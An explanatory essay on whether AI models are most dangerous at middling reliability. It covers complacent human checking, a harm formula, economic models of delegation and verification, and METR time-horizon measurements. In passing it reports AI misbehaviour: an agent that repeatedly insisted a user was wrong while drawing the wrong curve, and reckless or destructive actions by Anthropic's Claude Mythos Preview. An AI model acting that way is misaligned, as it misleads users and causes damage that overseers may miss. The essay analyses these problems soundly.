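# The risk of using AI models on tasks they can only just do

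## The claim that moderately reliable AI is the most dangerous

People usually start using an AI model for a task before it can do the task dependably. A model that drafts a correct contract half the time already saves a lawyer some typing, and one that gets nine in ten right saves much more. Several writers on computing and AI safety have argued that this in-between stage is more dangerous than the earlier stage, when the model was plainly bad at the work.

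Suppose a bookkeeper has an AI assistant match invoices to orders and prepare the payments, and it gets nine payments in ten right. In the first week she checks every payment against its invoice. The work is dull and most checks find no error, so by the third month she only glances at the total before approving the batch. The assistant still gets one payment in ten wrong, but now those payments go out. If it had got only three in ten right, she would have checked everything or, more likely, gone back to doing the job by hand.

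Users like her exist. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked users for permission before running a command on their computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands were probably safe. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with an automatic check. Users do still read some of what they are asked to approve, since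 they rejected 39% of the plans of work that Claude Code presented.

### Agents, delegation and the edge of capability

The bookkeeper's assistant is an AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools such as a browser, a file system or a payments page. The model picks an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model stops. Unlike a chatbot's mistake, which stays on the screen until a person acts on it, an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone notices it, if anyone ever does.

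Delegation means handing a task to a model instead of doing it oneself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it more fully as also transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and some basis for trust between the parties. Everyday delegation is looser. The bookkeeper has handed over the task and, in effect, the authority to pay, but an unpaid supplier will still call her. She has also given away more discretion than she may realise because, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out, people delegate in short, underspecified instructions, and the agent then decides how to do the work and how to report on it.

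The edge of a model's capability is the range of tasks that it completes sometimes but not dependably. A marginal deployment is real use of a model on tasks in that range. Both terms apply to a model and a task together, so one model can be dependable at summarising email but at its edge when drawing a diagram. *It's time to be right* (Brooker, 2026) gives an example from work on AI agents at Amazon's cloud business. Brooker asked an agent to draw a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with unusually heavy tails, and it took five tries. The first drawing showed a normal distribution, the next three were spiky or broken, and each time the agent insisted that Brooker was wrong about the curve.

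Brooker knew what the curve looks like. Someone who did not would probably have accepted the first drawing, which showed a different and more familiar distribution. That would have been an uncaught failure, a wrong result that nobody notices before it takes effect.

### Where the valley is supposed to lie

The best-known short statement of the claim is John D. Cook's *The valley of medium reliability* (2018), which argues that safety can fall before it rises as a technology becomes more reliable. Household electricity fails often enough that people keep candles, and hospitals, where a power cut could be disastrous, have backup systems. The danger is greater when a supply is reliable enough that nobody prepares for an outage and important enough that an outage does harm. In Cook's account, satellite navigation was once so poor that drivers treated its directions as suggestions. It became dangerous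 when it improved enough for drivers to trust it too much, then less dangerous as it improved further. Cook expected AI to follow the same pattern and added a reason unrelated to trust, which is that AI failures become stranger as they become rarer, so safeguards built around human mistakes may not stop them.

Cook's other example is flood insurance. People on a flood plain have it, people on a mountain don't need it, and the people most at risk live in between, where a flood is possible but hasn't happened yet. The example is good, but it only shows that uninsured losses are highest in between. Houses on the flood plain still flood most often, because insurance doesn't prevent flooding. Cook also notes that mortgage lenders require flood-plain households to have insurance, so not all of them bought it out of prudence, and users of a poor AI system have no lender to require precautions of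 them.

Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in an online reference work with many articles on AI safety, illustrates how a more reliable robotic car can be more dangerous. If the car decides correctly 99% of the time, its driver has to take over every day, and so stays alert and in practice. If it decides correctly 99.99% of the time, the driver has to take over only one day in a hundred, and so relaxes, loses the skill, and crashes after a couple of months.

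The figures imply about a hundred decisions a day, so over a hundred days the 99% car makes about a hundred errors and the 99.99% car makes about one. The second car would crash more often only if its driver were more than a hundred times as likely to miss any given error. That is possible if the first driver is very alert and the second is looking at a phone, but it is a large effect to expect from complacency (people's tendency to check a system less when it usually works).

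Safety can also dip when everyone stays alert. People may adopt a system too early, for conditions it cannot yet handle, and overall safety falls because the machine has replaced someone who did the job better. On this account, the dip begins with adoption and ends when the machine becomes better than the person it replaced, so its position depends on how good that person was. Human drivers make very few fatal mistakes per hour of driving, so a self-driving car could be right nearly all the time and still be less safe than the driver it replaced. For a job that people do badly, there might be no dip at all.

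More recent versions of the claim are about chatbots and agents, and they put the most dangerous level of reliability much lower. *The 70% Reliability Uncanny Valley* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues that a feature that fails 70% of the time is harmless, because its users learn within a week to verify everything, and that a feature that succeeds 70% of the time is worse. However, the post is mainly about lost trust in a product, and it describes the failures as visible, which means somebody has caught them. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests, without giving a number, that people might stop checking facts altogether once AI is accurate enough, often enough.

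One version puts the danger at a failure rate of 30% and another at 0.01%, a 3,000-fold difference. Part of the gap arises because Arbital counts single decisions and the blog post counts whole outputs. If a day's driving takes 100 decisions and is counted as one output, the 99.99% car has a faultless day about 99% of the time and the 99% car about 37% of the time. Counting by the day brings the two versions closer, but they still disagree, and none of the figures comes from a measurement.

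The numbers reflect a real dispute about what keeps people alert. By Arbital's reasoning, the bookkeeper should have kept checking, since an assistant that gets one payment in ten wrong would give her a reminder every day. But the errors remind her only if she finds out about them. A car's drift towards a barrier is obvious at once, while a payment to the wrong account may go unnoticed until the supplier complains. "Moderately reliable" may therefore not correspond to a single success rate (the share of attempts that end in a correct result). People might stop checking even a poor system if its errors come to light late, whereas a system whose errors come to light quickly would have to be very good before they stopped.

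### Three meanings of "worst"

The claim that moderately reliable AI systems cause the worst failures can mean that they cause the most total harm across all users, the most harm per task on average, or the single most severe failure. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, show that total harm can be large even when the harm per use is small. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports a test by the AI startup Oumi on 4,326 searches. The answers were accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had moved to a newer model. The case is roughly that of the bookkeeper's assistant, at a much larger scale. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and the article puts the wrong answers at tens of millions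 an hour. If every search produced an Overview and the test's error rate held for all of them, the number would be about fifty million. Google replied that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people actually search for, so the total is rough. A typical error does very little harm. One Overview, for example, said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986.

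The error rate fell from 15% to 9% between the two tests, so the average answer became safer, but the total number of errors fell only if use grew by less than two thirds. Answers also became harder to check. The share of correct answers that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% in October to 56% in February.

Harm per use may well be greatest for systems that fall well short of moderate reliability. Brooker sorts agents by how often they fail and how serious the failures are. An agent whose failures are both frequent and serious has almost no users beyond true believers and early adopters. Each runs a large risk, but there are so few of them that the total risk stays small. An agent that fails often on trivial things has more users, because plenty of work does not need to be done well.

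Brooker and Cook disagree about who will use agents that fail rarely but seriously. Brooker expects nearly all the users to be experts, because only experts can review and repair the results. If so, these agents will do limited harm in total, because their users are the people best able to catch the errors. Cook expects everyone to use them because failures are rare. Who is right depends on whether people can tell how bad a failure would be before they have seen one, and Cook's uninsured households suggest that they often cannot.

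The most harm a system can cause in a single failure depends on what it can do and what its users have given it access to, and has little to do with averages.

### The case against very good systems

A serious rival to the claim, on that last meaning, is that the gravest failures come from systems that are very good at their work. Anthropic gave a version of this view in April 2026, in an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company called the model the best-aligned it had released, meaning roughly the one that best does what its developers and users intend, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in more danger, because clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places.

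Anthropic gave three reasons why greater capability raises the risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it misunderstands a request or pursues a bad goal. Its methods are often less intuitive to ordinary users, so casual oversight catches less. It also works well with more autonomy and wider access, which gives users a reason to watch it less. The company found that reckless or destructive actions were rarer than with earlier models but tended to have more dramatic consequences.

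The last two of these reasons, that people hand over more and check less, could have come from Cook or Arbital. The disagreement is about what happens once AI is more than moderately reliable. Cook expects safety to improve again, while Anthropic expects the worst accidents. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because the comparison with guides doesn't specify which climbs kill the seasoned guide's clients. If they die on climbs that the guide completes only some of the time, the deaths happen at the edge of the guide's ability, and Anthropic's view becomes the original claim applied to harder tasks. If they die on routes the guide has led a hundred times, the original claim is wrong about severity.

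Expert opinion does not settle the matter. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several anonymous rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. Two risks tied for the highest expected severity, at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. One was "dangerous capabilities", which the panel gave on average a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (more than a million deaths, for example, or over $100 billion in damage). The other was competition that pushes developers to release "unsafe and error-prone systems". The rating for dangerous capabilities gives the rival view only limited support, because that category also includes deliberate misuse by people and the experts were about as worried about AI being released too early.

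### What the harm is made of

The total harm from delegated work depends on how much work people delegate, how often the model fails, how often its failures go unnoticed, and how much harm each unnoticed failure does. Harm per use depends only on the last three factors. The severity of the worst single failure depends mostly on the last one, although delegating more work also makes a rare disaster more likely.

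As a model improves at a task, it fails less often, but people may also use it more, check it less, and trust it with jobs where mistakes are more serious. These factors may also be related. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents about ways an agent can mishandle a task, and the failures users rated as more severe were also the ones they thought were harder to notice. The study measured only perceptions, and it excluded cases where the agent was unable to do the task, which are the central cases at the edge of capability. If the same pattern holds in those cases, the failures users miss will do more harm than the average failure, and an estimate of harm based on the average will be too low.

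The bookkeeper's assistant could improve from getting nine in ten tasks right to ninety-nine in a hundred, and she might respond by letting it pay all the company's bills without checking them. Its failure rate would be a tenth of what it was, so the company would be worse off only if the amount of work, the share of errors missed and the cost of each missed error, multiplied together, grew more than tenfold.

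## When harm peaks at middling reliability, and when it does not

The bookkeeper's sum covered a single improvement, from 90% to 99%. A formula extends it to any success rate:

H = N × D(p) × (1 − p) × m(p) × L(p)

Here H is total harm and p is the model's success rate on the tasks people delegate to it. N is the number of tasks they could delegate, D is the share they do delegate, m is the chance that a failure goes uncaught, and L is the average loss from an uncaught failure. D, m and L may all change with p. Harm per use is (1 − p) × m × L.

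Risk analysts often multiply factors in this way. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses hazard × exposure × vulnerability. In its example of car crashes, driving slower reduces the hazard, taking less dangerous roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to the formula above. It multiplies the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of that harm. It assumes that automation changes neither the failure rate nor the severity, so any extra loss from more automation comes from failures that nobody stops. That assumption suits a company deciding how far to automate with its existing system. But the claim in *The valley of medium reliability* is about what people do when the system gets better, so the other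 factors must be able to vary with p.

### Where the peak falls

Total harm rises with p for as long as D, m and L together grow faster, in proportion, than failures shrink. Taking the logarithm of the formula and differentiating gives the exact condition:

D′/D + m′/m + L′/L > 1/(1 − p)

Each term on the left is the proportional growth of one factor per unit of p. N drops out if it is constant. Harm peaks where the left side falls to equal the right. The condition for harm per use is the same without D′/D.

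The right side rises steeply as the model improves. One percentage point of improvement removes 2% of failures when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 10% of them at 90%, and all of them at 99%. D and m cannot grow fast enough to match this for long, because both are shares that cannot exceed 100%. If N and L also have a ceiling, total harm is at most N × L × (1 − p), which falls to zero as p approaches 100%. Total harm is also close to zero when the model never succeeds, because hardly anyone delegates to it.

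Under these assumptions, total harm almost certainly peaks at some level of reliability, but that level could be 20% or 99.99%. Most improvements to current models reduce total harm if the peak is at 20%, but increase it if the peak is at 99.99%.

N may also change. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to produce. Better screening halves the agency's error rate, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

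### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented. They show what happens to 1,000 tasks as a model improves, first with a loss of 1 for every uncaught failure and then with losses that grow because people trust the model with more important work.

| Success rate | Tasks delegated | Failures | Share uncaught | Total harm, loss fixed at 1 | Harm per use, loss fixed at 1 | Rising loss per uncaught failure | Total harm, rising loss |
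|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 14 | 10% | 1.4 | 0.07 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 30% | 27 | 0.09 | 3 | 81 |
| 90% | 700 | 70 | 60% | 42 | 0.06 | 10 | 420 |
| 99% | 950 | 9.5 | 90% | 8.6 | 0.009 | 100 | 855 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 950 |

With the loss fixed, total harm is highest at 90% and harm per use at 70%. Between those two rows the average delegated task becomes a third less harmful, but people delegate more than twice as many. A user could reasonably welcome the improvement while a regulator worried about it. (With only five rows, the true peak in total harm could be anywhere between 70% and 99%.)

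More delegation or less checking is enough on its own to produce a peak. If people delegated all 1,000 tasks at every success rate, total harm would be 70, 90, 60, 9 and 1. If they delegated as in the table but always missed half the failures, it would be 7, 45, 35, 4.8 and 0.5. Both series peak at a 70% success rate, and the peak moves to 90% only when the two effects are combined. If neither delegation nor checking changed, harm would fall steadily as the success rate rose.

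With rising losses, total harm never falls. The loss per failure has to grow about fivefold to cancel the improvement in reliability from 90% to 99%, and ninefold to cancel the improvement from 99% to 99.9%. The harm also shifts from many small failures to a few large ones, going from 27 uncaught failures with a loss of 3 each at 70% reliability to roughly one with a loss of 1,000 at 99.9%.

Two works disagree about whether losses (L in the formula) grow faster than failures shrink. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) describes a climber whose safety equipment lets her get higher before she falls, so that the fall is worse. This argument works if she is sure to fall eventually, but not if the equipment prevents the fall altogether. *Truthful AI* (2021) accepts that people who trust an AI's statements will base bigger decisions on them, often without verification, and that rare falsehoods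 could then do large-scale harm. It still expects more truthful AI to reduce total harm, because many small harms can outweigh a few large ones.

### When unchecked delegation pays

How much people delegate is their own choice, and the simplest model of that choice is a user who weighs gains against losses. Suppose a success is worth V to her, a failure costs her L, and she does not check the results. On average, delegating a task earns her p × V − (1 − p) × L, which is positive when

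p > L/(V + L)

With V = 100 and L = 400, she breaks even if the model succeeds 80% of the time, assuming the task would otherwise not get done. If she could do it herself for a net gain of 40, the model would have to succeed more than 88% of the time to be worth using.

At an 80% success rate, she gains an average of 80 per task from successes and loses 80 from failures, so she breaks even. At 90% her average loss from failures is 40 and her net gain is 50, and at 99% the loss is 4 and the net gain is 95. Among the success rates at which she would delegate at all, her expected loss is therefore greatest and her net gain smallest at the 80% threshold. If all users were like her, total harm would jump from zero to its maximum at 80% and then fall as reliability rose. Real users have different amounts at stake, so they start delegating at different success rates. Someone with only 100 to lose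 would start at 50%, and someone with 9,900 to lose would wait for 99%.

The same rule gives a reason to expect L to grow as the model improves. Under this rule, a user who does not check will accept any possible loss up to V × p/(1 − p). With V still at 100, that limit is 900 at a 90% success rate, 9,900 at 99% and 99,900 at 99.9%. It rises about as fast as failures become rarer. If people always took on the riskiest task the rule allowed, their expected loss per task would be p × V, which goes up as the model improves. Most people will stay far below the limit because they have no tasks that risky. The bookkeeper's assistant, for instance, cannot pay out more than the company has or can borrow.

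Now let the user check. A check costs k, and a share m of failures still gets through. She discards the failures she catches, at no further loss. Her average gain is p × V − (1 − p) × m × L − k, and two thresholds follow:

- Delegating with checks beats not delegating when p > (m × L + k)/(V + m × L).
- Dropping the checks beats keeping them when p > 1 − k/((1 − m) × L).

If a check costs 20 and catches three in four failures, these thresholds are 60% and about 93%. Her expected loss from failures is 40 per task at 60% and falls to about 7 just below 93%. Above 93%, she stops checking because a check costs more than it saves her, and her expected loss from failures jumps to about 27. It does not return to 7 until the model succeeds more than 98% of the time.

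Her calculation leaves out losses to other people. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 400, of which she bears 100 and others bear 300. Without checks, she will start delegating at 50% reliability, where she breaks even and everyone else loses 150 per task on average. If we count everyone's losses, the break-even point is still 80%. Between 50% and 80%, she gains from delegating, but it does more harm than good overall.

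### Published models of adoption

The break-even rule treats all tasks as equally hard for the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them. The correct answer drifts randomly from one task to the next, so the AI's expected error is small near a known point and large in the middle of a wide gap. Users cannot see where the known points are.

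A user's tasks also fall in wide gaps between known points more often than the average gap width would suggest. Gans compares the AI to a bridge that alternates spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends four fifths of the walk on the long spans, so the length of the span she is on averages 6.8 metres over the walk. In the full model this effect doubles the expected error, to 1/(3λ), where λ is the density of known points. A user who cannot choose which tasks to use the AI for adopts it only if that error is no greater than q, the error she can tolerate. Her net gain per task is 1 − 1/R, where R = 3λq. This gain is zero at the adoption threshold, R = 1, as in the break-even rule.

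A user who could see the likely error on each task would do much better, because she would use the AI only where the error was tolerable. She would gain something at any value of R. At the threshold where the first user gains nothing, she would gain about a third of what a perfect AI would be worth, according to Gans's formula. Scaling the AI up does not remove her advantage, because it shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion, so the wide ones stay just as wide relative to the rest.

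The users in Gans's model know the average error, which real adopters often do not. They also bear all the losses themselves, so they never adopt an AI that does them more harm than good on average. In a related paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans shows that losses in use exceed those on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most common tasks are the ones the AI handles worst. A published benchmark score can therefore be a poor estimate of p.

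Adoption can do net harm when the person who delegates bears only part of the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to do a task, delegate it, or delegate it and check, and an employer who cares mainly about the result. In its numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. For a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors and who would spend 1 unit of effort on the task, delegating saves that unit but loses her 1.4 units through fewer successes, so she does the work herself. Once the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses her only 0.7 units, so she delegates without checking. Her success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and her employer loses about 1 unit on balance, even though nobody misjudged anything. The same improvement benefits the employer if the worker was already delegating.

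*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes a similar drop. Productivity stays level while the AI is too unreliable to use, then falls suddenly when its reliability reaches the adoption threshold.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a case where the loss falls on third parties. An expert, such as a lawyer, chooses between a safe course, such as settling a case, and a risky one, such as going to trial. When the expert is liable for harm to the client, she ignores the AI's advice to take the risk if its accuracy is low, checks the advice if accuracy is middling, and follows it without checking if accuracy is high. With the parameter values used in one of the paper's illustrations, she checks when the AI is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. If the AI's developer is liable instead, with the same values, she never checks and takes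 the risky course whenever the AI favours it.

De Chiara and colleagues also prove that the liable expert's choices, including her choice to stop checking, are the best ones for society. On that view, it is not a mistake to leave a very accurate AI unchecked, even though more errors get through than if she checked its work. But this result depends on the expert paying for the harm, and when she does, the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy that customers cannot observe.

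*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying people to keep checking becomes expensive as AI improves. A final answer is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so when the AI errs once in a hundred tasks, a reviewer's effort changes the result at most once in a hundred. Under simple pay-for-accuracy schemes, the pay needed to maintain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to one over the AI's error rate. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an earlier version of this result, by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the AI is deliberately wrong and paying reviewers a bonus for getting them right, so that effort depends on the number of planted errors rather than the number the AI makes. Without such a remedy, an employer with a fixed budget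 for pay should expect m to rise with p. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds that companies automate a task when automation costs less than the wage, but verify the result only when verification fits a separate budget, so cheaper automation can bring in work that nobody will pay to check.

Decisions can get worse before they get better as AI advice improves, even when nobody's interests conflict over who bears the losses from failures. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a doctor deciding whom to treat. Of every ten patients, one is severely ill and would gain a lot from treatment, three would gain a little, and six would be harmed. Without AI, the doctor runs costly tests. With an AI that identifies the severe cases perfectly, she treats those patients and stops testing the others, so the patients who would have gained a little go untreated. The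 quality of her decisions falls by 17.6%, although she is better off once the saving on tests is counted. Chen and colleagues prove that wherever advice can do this kind of harm, there is a way to make it steadily more informative so that quality first falls and then rises. They construct this sequence of improvements for the proof, so it isn't evidence that real models improve that way. They also prove that the harm cannot occur when there are only two possibilities to tell apart, such as whether a payment is right or wrong.

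*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) places the dip at low capability instead of middling capability. Its worker shares some of the AI's information but treats the AI's opinion as independent, so she counts some evidence twice. A weak AI makes her less accurate because it mostly repeats what she already knows. With a moderately capable AI, working together helps, but a strong AI does better alone than the two do together. The more she trusts the AI, the better it has to be before it helps. The model assumes that she uses the AI's opinion however weak it is, whereas Gans's users would refuse a weak AI. The stage at which harm peaks therefore depends largely on whether people can refuse a poor system, and an employee whose company has built one into her software may not be able to.

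### What would have to be measured

Locating the peak with any of these models requires data on the factors in the formula. For p, this is the success rate on the tasks that people delegate, which may stay flat as the AI model improves if people respond by giving it harder work. Estimating D requires counts of both the tasks people delegate and the similar tasks they keep for themselves, but a developer's usage logs contain only the delegated tasks.

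One way to measure m is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands did this, and its results imply that m was about 86%. The test tracked how m changed over a session but not how it changed with the model's success rate.

The other method is to infer m from results, as Huang and colleagues do for one clinician who read 38 medical cases with and without AI. The clinician alone got 44.7% of the cases entirely right, the AI alone got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output got 39.5%, in about a third less time than alone. From this they calculate that the clinician caught 9% of the AI's errors, which would put m at 91%. But 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases differ by a single case, so one more correct reading with the AI would have roughly doubled the 9% estimate, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. They present the calculation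 to illustrate the method, not to test their model.

L is harder to measure because it is the average loss from failures that nobody caught in time. Losses from caught failures are a poor substitute if more serious failures are harder to notice, as the users in Mittal and colleagues' survey believed. L also has to include losses to people who never chose to use the model and who may not know that one was involved.

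Researchers would need to measure each factor for the same users and the same kind of work before and after a model improves. Comparing users of a poor model with users of a good one would mix the effect of reliability with differences in who chose each model and what they had at stake. The change in L matters most at high success rates, where D and m have little room left to grow.

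## How time horizons locate the edge of what a model can do

Researchers have measured the success rate more systematically than the other factors in the formula. Much of this work comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and reports the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, at which the model's predicted success rate equals a stated level, such as 50% or 80%. A model can dependably do most tasks far shorter than its horizons, and most tasks far longer are beyond it. The edge of its capability lies in between. Horizons have grown at a fairly steady pace, so they also give an estimate of how long a task stays at the edge.

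A horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent spends on it. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a financial testing tool to run much faster on a graphics chip takes eight hours.

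METR got these times by paying skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they could. These people had about five years of relevant experience on average and generally worked from the same instructions as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of everyone who succeeded, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time.

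Each agent then attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the curve has the shape of a falling S. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

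t(p) = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is therefore h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1 and a smaller fraction when β is lower. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as 50% horizons. The curve gives the average success rate over tasks of equal length, including some that a model always completes and some that it never completes.

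### GPT-5 as an example

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted from METR's report. These two numbers determine the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.815

Putting 99% into the formula then gives

t(99%) = 137 × (1/99)^(1/0.815) ≈ 0.49 minutes

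or about 30 seconds. The 90% horizon comes to about 9 minutes and the 20% horizon to about 12½ hours. If the edge of capability means success rates between 20% and 80%, GPT-5's edge ran from 25 minutes of human work to more than a day's work, a thirtyfold range. A user who insisted on 99% could have handed over only jobs of half a minute, which are hardly worth the trouble of delegating.

The 30-second figure is unreliable, as the same calculation for a later model shows. In February 2026, METR measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Those figures give a slope of about 0.60 and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. But a model with a 50% horizon five times as long as GPT-5's is unlikely to be less dependable on half-minute tasks.

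The shape of the curve is probably the cause. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) refitted Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over 2 hours. With those figures, the 99% horizon would be close to 4 minutes, more than ten times the earlier estimate.

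METR also found a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Until March 2026, the procedure included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was calculated before the correction. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's older data separately and got a slope of 1.11 for GPT-5. With the same 50% horizon, that slope gives a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes, four times the figure calculated from the published horizons.

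METR declines to report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be very sensitive to broken tasks. Suppose METR ran a model eight times on each of 20 tasks of about the same length. A model with a true success rate of 99% would fail fewer than two of the 160 attempts on average. If one task had a faulty scorer that rejected every answer, the measured success rate would drop to about 94%.

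### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by h:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks should complete 81% of two-hour tasks. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

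With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would have a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes and an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. METR's published 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so the rule overestimated GPT-5 on shorter tasks, at least before any correction for the fitting mistake. It was more accurate for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It predicted an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio was 0.25, within the margin of error.

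People fit the rule less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes, though he warned that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve, p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the timescale. When k is 1, the curve is Ord's original half-life rule, and when k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The value of k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more success on very long tasks and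 less on very short ones, so agents would be less dependable on short tasks than the half-life rule implies.

A Weibull curve through GPT-5's two published horizons gives a 99% horizon of about 14 seconds, half the logistic curve's estimate. The gap can be much wider when both curves are fitted to all the results. Ord cites a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic one, and notes that the logistic curve fits the data only slightly better. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle, where most of the information is, so METR's results can't show which curve is right at 99%.

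Zhao disputes that these data show a falling failure rate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 40% chance on the other half. It will complete 65% of one-hour tasks and 48.5% of two-hour tasks. About 75% of the attempts that get through the first hour also get through the second. This is higher than the 65% for the first hour because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the risk on each kind of task stays constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao proves that a logistic curve is consistent even with a failure rate that rises during a task.

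Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the failure rate falls, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models in the older data. This analysis assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task.

Zhao then tested that assumption by having a small open model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. In one experiment, the model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same chain continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in only 573 of 800. Later experiments traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger effect. The tasks were artificial, but they show that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. Multiplying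 the success rates of short tasks can therefore overstate the success rate of a long one.

When Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, its failure rate fell back to about that of a 24-step chain. Splitting a long job into short ones may therefore make it more reliable, provided someone checks each result before it is used in the next piece.

### METR's November 2026 results

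By spring 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models well, so in May it added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report results from a new suite with much longer tasks. On the tasks with checkable answers, public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

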